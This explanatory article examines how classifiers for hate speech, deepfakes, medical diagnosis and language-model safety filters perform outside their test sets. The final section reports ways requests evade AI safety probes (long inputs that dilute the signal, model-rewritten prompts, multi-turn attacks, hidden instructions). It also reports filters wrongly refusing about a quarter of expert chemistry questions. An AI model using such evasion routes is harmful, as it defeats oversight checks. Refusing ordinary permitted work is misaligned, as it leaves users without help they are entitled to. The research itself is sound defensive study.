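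Anyone with the classifier's raw scores can calculate exactly what average precision would be if only the base rate had changed. They would give each harmless tweet in the held-out set more weight, until hateful tweets made up 0.16% of the total, and then recompute average precision. Any gap between that figure and the 34% on random tweets reflects a real difference in how well the classifier ranks posts. Comparing the AUC on both sets is a simpler check. Neither Twitter study makes either comparison. The NaijaHate paper gives the rarity of hate as a possible reason for the gap but does not measure its effect, and the HateDay paper reports only average precision.

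Surprisingly, the same rough method suggests that the academic posts were harder to classify than the ordinary tweets in HateDay. In most HateDay samples, the 1% of tweets that the best classifier scored highest contained between 20% and 40% of the hate, and the top 10% contained between 70% and 90%. The midpoints of these ranges imply an average precision of around 70% if a fifth of the tweets were hateful, well above the roughly 45% that Perspective averaged on the academic datasets. This is plausible because many teams collected the academic posts by searching for abusive words, and the pool mixes different definitions of hate that no single classifier could satisfy.

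Moderators still have to deal with the low precision, whatever its cause. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, that is 5.1 million tweets a day.

A classifier can also lose its ability to rank posts. One network in the NaijaHate study had an average precision of 84% on held-out posts from the US dataset it was trained on, but 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. The same network trained on Nigerian tweets scored 22.5% on those random tweets. The base rate was the same for both versions, so the difference must come from the training data. The version trained on US posts gave high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting because the greeting contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in American English.

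A larger study of the same day on Twitter also suggests that a classifier can rank tweets usefully even when its precision is low. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 540,000 tweets under Twitter's policy at the time, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful on average across the eight languages. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, reached high recall only with very low precision. Yet about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores from the best conventional classifier for each language. Human reviewers could therefore find about half the hateful tweets by reading only that 3.2%, although only 4.5% of the tweets they read would be hateful.

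### Deepfake detectors fell to chance

A deepfake is an image, video or recording generated or altered with AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images circulating in 2024. It reports that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with the test data in the detectors' original papers. A change in the share of fakes does not affect AUC, so it cannot have caused these falls.

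The percentages understate the damage, because a random ranking already has an AUC of 0.5. The first two rows below are averages over the three main detectors for each medium. For video they imply a fall of 41%, somewhat less than the paper's headline figure:

| AUC | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source detectors on their original test data | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The same detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
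| Best open-source detector after retraining | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial detector | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

By contrast, the best NaijaHate classifier had an AUC of about 0.86 on random tweets, estimated by joining its published points with straight lines. It could still tell most hateful tweets from harmless ones, whereas the deepfake detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell fake from real.

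Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a non-random sample of online content. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public that September. The team added X posts that users had flagged in Community Notes as possibly manipulated. People tend to submit an item because they can't tell whether it is real, so both the fakes and the genuine items are probably harder to classify than average. The team then removed images and videos without realistic faces, along with anything they could not confidently label.

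AUC depends on how hard the fakes and the genuine items are to classify, so part of the drop may come from how people chose what to submit. The detectors might do better on a random sample of uploads. But some detectors improved greatly on the same kind of material after retraining, so the difficulty of the items doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Old training data and poor tuning

Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The audio detectors recovered most of their lost AUC, but the image detectors improved little, and the best was only 69% accurate. One image detector, a simple classifier built on a pretrained vision model, labelled every image fake and was 63% accurate.

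Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised that simple design's accuracy to 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial detector. With 789 test images, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the two are effectively tied. Always answering "fake" would score 61%. The improvement came from training all of the pretrained network's weights instead of only a final layer, choosing a better learning rate, and trying newer networks.

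The original version of this detector had an AUC of 0.94 on its own test data and 0.56 on the 2024 images. Retuning raised the AUC on those images to 0.89, recovering nearly nine-tenths of the loss. For images, most of the gap seems to have come from unsuitable training data and poor tuning rather than any limit on what a detector can learn.

But the 81% is itself an internal test score. The training and test images came from the same collectors, year and websites, so the score does not show how the detector would do on the next year's fakes. The collection also kept near-copies, such as different crops of one video, which would inflate the score if they fell on both sides of the split.

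In *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on images from Reddit, X and Facebook. Their own detector had an average precision of 98.9% on standard benchmarks, but none of the detectors they tried exceeded 80% on the social media images. In the usual training data, the genuine photographs were compressed JPEG files and the fakes were uncompressed PNG files, so a detector could learn to tell them apart by file format. When they retrained their detector on images from one social network and tested it on the others, it scored 93.7%. This supports the view that training data caused much of the gap. However, they found their fakes through hashtags such as #midjourney, so the images came from people who labelled them as AI-made and were not trying to deceive anyone.

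Retraining did not narrow every gap in accuracy. In the 2024 collection, two video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, which underlie most recent image and video tools, than on other videos. After retraining, this gap shrank to 5%. But the gap for videos with an altered object or body instead of an altered face grew from 17% to 35%. Most video detectors check for manipulated faces, so retraining on new examples alone may not enable them to detect other changes.

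### Detectors tested in 2026

Detectors trained on old fakes still do badly on new ones. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (2026) trained a new video detector only on *FaceForensics++*, a 2019 collection that remains a standard training set. The detector's AUC on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 test videos was 0.66, which is far from reliable but higher than the AUCs of the two other detectors the researchers ran on the same videos.

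*LAION-Mobile* (2026) rules out the possibility that such results arose because researchers had set up older detectors incorrectly. The paper first reproduced most of the published scores it checked, using the original test images. It then ran twelve detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 benchmark and found AUCs between 0.42 and 0.62. With the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. Five did significantly worse than chance, so the features they had learned to associate with fakes were now more common in genuine photographs.

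Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, built a dataset from 26 forgery methods and clips from five social platforms. They attribute detectors' failures to outdated forgeries in training data and to the captions, stickers and filters that users add to videos. They report that detectors with 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++ reach 68.2% on real-world deepfakes and about 80% on the new dataset as a whole. These figures are hard to interpret because fakes make up 77% of the new dataset. If the test used the same mix, a program that labelled everything fake would be 77% accurate.

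Some commercial detectors performed much better on recent fakes. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, tested 36 detectors on 100 images they had picked for difficulty, 79 of them fake. The best commercial service had an AUC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 96%. The other four commercial services had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.92, general-purpose AI models from 0.47 to 0.79, and open-source detectors from 0.17 to 0.87. The researchers describe the collection as a stress test, not a measure of accuracy in the field, and its 21 genuine images are too few to measure false alarms reliably.

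Their results also show that a detector can rank images well and still misclassify many of them. TruthScan, a commercial service, had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold the researchers used for every detector it caught only 35% of the fakes. Its accuracy was 49%, whereas labelling every image fake would have scored 79%. It flagged no genuine images as fake, so a lower threshold could have caught many more fakes. If accuracy falls on new data, an organisation should check whether the threshold is the problem before retraining, because moving a threshold needs far fewer labelled examples than building a new detector.

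### Whose test set was it?

The size of these drops may not be typical of internal test sets, because most of these studies compare public datasets with real content. The difference between faces from 2019 used to train a detector and videos from 2024 used to test it is larger than a company would normally see between a test set built from last month's uploads and its current content. Shortcuts are a further reason for caution, since *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites work that attributes much of the apparent progress on public benchmarks to them.

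NaijaHate avoids this problem because its test tweets and random tweets came from the same platform and were labelled under the same rules. But it covers one country and 49 hateful tweets, and no platform was using its classifiers. Platforms also have information that outside researchers lack, such as a user's history and reports from other users. They could compare their internal test scores with results on random samples of their own traffic, but Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms' transparency reports omit detailed performance figures or present them in ways that are hard to interpret.

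## Do medical classifiers keep their accuracy at a new hospital?

Medical researchers have published many comparisons of the kind that online platforms keep private. They test a finished classifier on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. This is called external validation. By contrast, a held-out test set usually comes from the same hospitals as the training data, with the same scanners, record-keeping and mix of patients.

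External validation does not fully reproduce real use. Researchers often run the classifier on stored images or records, and no doctor acts on the results. In a prospective study, they run it on patients as they arrive. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the classifier, so that researchers can compare the two groups' outcomes.

### How often radiology algorithms do worse elsewhere

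Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested algorithms for diagnosing disease from medical images. The studies reported internal and external results for 86 algorithms, on measures that run from 0 to 1:

| Change at external validation | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |
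| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Did not fall | 16 | 19% |

Performance fell for 70 of the 86 algorithms. If changing hospitals made no difference, rises and falls would be about equally common, so some loss is clearly the norm. But about half of the 86 lost less than 0.05 or nothing. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review of work published from 2015 to 2019, found an average drop of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many studies.

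Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with a larger or smaller drop. They had expected algorithms developed on more data to have smaller drops, but Radiology Business, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes them as finding no significant effect of the development dataset's size or the number of institutions that contributed to it. The studies covered different diseases and used different measures, and their external test sets were typically small, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

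They also distrusted some of the improvements. The largest came on a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. The true average loss may be larger than the published average, since teams have less reason to publish poor external results.

### A pneumonia classifier that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for the cause of such losses. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on Mount Sinai's images, one on NIH's and one on both, and kept each patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data. The AUCs at each place were:

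| Training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained at Mount Sinai lost 0.085 at NIH. More than half of that loss seems to reflect harder images or noisier labels at NIH, because even the network trained there reached only 0.750. The NIH network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network on the same patients. Comparing a network's internal and external scores can therefore overstate or understate the effect of training it at another hospital. The drops in Indiana were not statistically significant, though its data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

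The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled test images, far above its score at either hospital alone. Of Mount Sinai's images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's. AUC compares each positive image with each negative one, and the published figures imply that in about three quarters of these pairs, the positive came from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. A classifier can get all of those pairs right by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. When Zech and colleagues ranked images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

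The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token mentioned earlier was a strong clue, but removing it would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

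To test whether differences in disease rates encourage this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the way the cases were divided between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on pooled internal test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
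| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The networks' ranking in Indiana is the exact reverse of their internal ranking. Each Indiana score has a margin of error of about 0.09, so networks next to each other in that ranking could be in the wrong order. But the gap between the internal and Indiana scores was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets, and there was almost no gap for the balanced one. A team that chose the network with the highest internal score would have picked the one that relied most on recognising the hospital.

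The same problem can arise inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A classifier that used the type of machine to predict pneumonia would keep its accuracy until the hospital moved or replaced a machine.

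### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better with early treatment. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which supplies a model that rescores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it.

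Much of this gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A model can do well on Epic's test by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating, though such alerts are of little help to those doctors.

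Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. The drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore does not measure what the model lost by moving to a new hospital.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes two relevant changes: Epic adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital now trains the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this version through 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, starting as soon as each one switched it on:

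| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's internal tests of this version gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which predicted the results at the four systems fairly well but were too low for two of them. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four systems had trained the new model locally, so the study can't show how it would perform without local training. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is, though the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version.

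No single threshold suited every hospital, even with a good AUC. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting them as missed cases would lower recall at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

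These AUCs also treat each visit as a single case, which the model gets right if it raises an alert at any time before sepsis begins. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alerts for every true one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported a larger difference, with an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction.

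### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A classifier can keep its accuracy and still work badly in a clinic. Google built a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result that the system was meant to give in ten minutes.

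For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The designers had set the system to reject low-quality photographs rather than guess from a blurred or dark image. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Staff told those patients to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

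Accuracy measured only on the photographs a system accepts excludes the patients whose photographs it rejects. Better classification would not have helped those patients, but a change in procedure did. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team began sending rejected images to eye specialists for review instead of automatically referring the patient.

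A prospective study run alongside these visits, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed results for 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The system had a recall of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and both had a false positive rate of about 4.5%. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the clinic could not photograph, so the system did well on the patients it assessed even though many visits had gone badly. Google has since licensed the system to partners in India and Thailand, and says the system has supported more than 600,000 screenings.

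### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the trial's AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with the system's findings available to them.

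*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. They then waited for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Measuring recall requires this wait because nobody knows on the day of screening which cancers the readers missed.

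| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Recall can be calculated from the first two rows, and for the AI group it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

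The drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, narrowly excludes such a rise. Most of the gain in recall therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have caused harm, so the gain may look better than it is. The expert panel thinks such harmless cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation for the gain, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

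MASAI measured radiologists working with a classifier, so it can't show whether the classifier alone matched its internal score. Norwegian data come closer to showing this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.928 for a newer version of Transpara in Norway's screening programme. Two other commercial systems had scored 0.928 and 0.921 in the same programme, and a model trained on Norwegian mammograms had scored 0.925. These figures come from separate studies, but they give no sign that the commercial systems were at a disadvantage to the locally trained model.

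The same study compared the newer version of Transpara with the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update mainly improved results on cancers that radiologists were already catching, so a single overall score would have exaggerated its benefit.

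### What the successful systems have in common

The evidence is mixed on whether broad training data, the most obvious explanation for success, helps classifiers keep their accuracy at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that training on data from several centres helped, whereas Yu and colleagues found no effect of the number of institutions. The pneumonia study suggests one reason they disagree. Adding a second hospital gives a classifier more variety to learn from, but if the disease is much more common at one hospital, the classifier can also use signs of which hospital a patient came from as a shortcut to predict the disease. The second Epic model was trained on each hospital's own records, which avoided the problem of unfamiliar hospitals.

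Controlled inputs probably helped too. Breast and eye screening programmes take the same few views of the same organ, mostly in people without symptoms, so images from different clinics look alike. A sepsis model, by contrast, depends on whichever tests and notes each hospital records. But stricter image standards also leave more patients without an answer, as happened in the Thai clinics.

In the Swedish screening study a radiologist also read every mammogram, and in the Thai study a retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. Their review protects patients from the classifier's mistakes but does not make the classifier more accurate. A hospital that adopts the software without the human readers can't expect the Swedish results.

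### Has the gap narrowed?

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 still report large losses of accuracy in some studies. The 2025 radiology review found that specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, fell by up to 24% at external validation, while recall usually stayed above 85%. An algorithm like this still finds most cases of disease at a new hospital but raises more false alarms.

Results also differ by type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists internal and external results for classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease. One that used brain scans was 96.4% accurate internally and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in India, and several that used recordings of brain activity lost less than five points. Classifiers that used speech did worse, and the AUC of one fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers, some of them Italian.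 Languages and recording conditions probably vary more than brain scans do. However, an internal accuracy close to 100% may be a sign of small or easy datasets.

The results look better for age-related macular degeneration, another eye disease. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) pooled nine studies with external validation and five without. Recall was nearly the same (91% with external validation and 90% without), as was the false positive rate (6% and 9%). But the two groups tested different algorithms, so the comparison could hide a drop in each algorithm's own accuracy.

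None of these reviews follows one task over the years, so they can't show whether the typical gap has shrunk. The sepsis model is the clearest case of improvement, and its developer changed both the labels and the training data. Prospective evidence is still rare outside a few screening programmes. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a review of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, 12 of the 13 studies used stored images.

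A classifier can also lose accuracy at the hospital where it was trained. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the original dataset, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022.

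## Do safety filters for language models keep their test scores on live traffic?

Companies that run large language models use classifiers to catch requests for help with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into computer systems. Harmful requests are rare, as hate speech is on Twitter. Some users also try to get past the filters, and conversations are private, so outside researchers can't label a random sample as they did with tweets.

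Developers build these filters in three main ways. A text classifier is a language model, often a small one, trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A prompted language model receives a written policy along with the conversation and judges whether the conversation breaks the policy. A probe is a much smaller classifier whose inputs are the protected model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In 2025, Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

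Many systems combine a filter that uses little computing power with a stronger one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power but does not cause a refusal, so developers can tolerate many more of them. The error rate of a single stage therefore differs from the error rate that users experience. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently arrived at similar designs.

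### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether probes can detect malicious prompts from sources absent from their training data. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent might process for a user.

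Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets before splitting them, so prompts from every dataset are in both the training and test data. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. For probes on the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

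Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allowed a comparison of accuracy on each source with and without training on it:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
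| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so any that the filter flagged were false positives. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that trained its filter on one collection of business emails could see a similar rise when its customers start sending a different kind.

One likely cause is that many of the datasets contain only one class. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar ones, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. In such a dataset, any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label, so a probe can use the layout of an Enron email as a shortcut, much as the pneumonia classifier used the hospital.

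To check this explanation, Fomin trained a classifier to name the source of a prompt from the same activations. It was right 89.1% of the time, so the information needed for the shortcut was available. But a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets cannot fully explain it. Fomin also removed 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Different teams may also disagree about what counts as malicious, which would lower scores on an unseen dataset even if the probe used no shortcuts.

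The overall AUC also doesn't show how much results differed between sources. On two datasets of direct requests for harmful content, each left out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. On a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 99%, while the probe for the smallest of the four models caught none. A company that moves its filter to a new model therefore needs to test it again.

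Prompted language models have a similar weakness, because their performance depends on the wording of the prompt. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions for detecting hidden commands. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%.

Leaving out a whole dataset is a stricter test than a random split, but it still doesn't test a filter on live traffic. Nearly half of Fomin's prompts were malicious, and the harmless ones came from a few public collections. Fomin points out that the method will understate the gap in production if the datasets were all built in similar ways, and may overstate or understate it if they don't resemble production traffic. The method also doesn't measure how well a filter works against people who adapt to it.

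### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Such requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers had some real traffic to work with, and they deliberately built distribution shifts into their tests.

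The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts and came from different distributions. The ordinary traffic in the training set came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic in the validation and test sets came from another. The team chose each probe's threshold using the validation set, which contained no ordinary prompts about coding, but all the ordinary prompts in the test set were about coding. Only the test set contained very long inputs, which the researchers made by combining requests with entire codebases. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

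| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives, short ordinary traffic | False positives, long ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

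The attention probe's failure on long inputs could hardly have been predicted from its results on short ones. It missed only slightly more short attacks than the selected probe did, but it missed 88% of the long ones.

The simplest probe failed because it scores every token and takes the average. A 100-token request makes up half of a 200-token input but only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token input, where it barely affects the average. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still spreads its weight over the entire input, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can together outweigh the few harmful ones.

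The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. Harmless text elsewhere in the input therefore doesn't dilute the signal, although a longer input is more likely to cause a false alarm. This change recovered most of the lost recall without long training examples. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

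A single overall score would have made the problem look minor. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average that counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had an error of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe.

The validation score was also a weak guide for choosing between nearly identical probes. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with keeping a typical version, but the median reduction across designs was only 0.3 points. The version that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they chose.

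The selected probe still performed poorly on other shifts. It missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to be harder to detect. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and the training set contained only 41 examples of these. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than for either system alone, though the margins of error were wide.

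Research by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. Their paper describes the deployment as successful but reports no error rates from live use.

### False alarms on expert questions

Anthropic has published a false positive figure for real conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested text classifiers designed to block information about chemical weapons on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points. Since hardly any users ask about chemical weapons, this is close to the false positive rate. The researchers also ran the classifiers on several sets of harmless chemistry questions:

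| Inputs | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Basic chemistry exam questions (MMLU) | 1.50% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry (WildChat) | 3.4% |
| Expert chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

The classifiers blocked about a quarter of the expert questions, but such questions are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the overall rate much. If they made up one conversation in 1,000, they would contribute only 0.026 percentage points. Eliminating all those false alarms would lower the rate from 0.38% to about 0.35%, a change too small to detect in a sample of 5,000. A research chemist could therefore find the service badly restricted even though the overall rate was low.

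The expert questions come from a test designed to be extremely hard, so working chemists may see fewer false alarms. The WildChat figure is closer to real use because it comes from conversations that people chose to share publicly. But OpenAI, which has compared WildChat with its own production data, cautions that such conversations may under-represent sensitive uses and that how people use AI has changed since. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on expert questions at the same level of protection, so newer filters may do better.

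A low false positive rate is informative only alongside recall, because moving the threshold to improve one worsens the other. The team had set an earlier prototype to favour protection over convenience, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

### Detecting cyber misuse by AI agents

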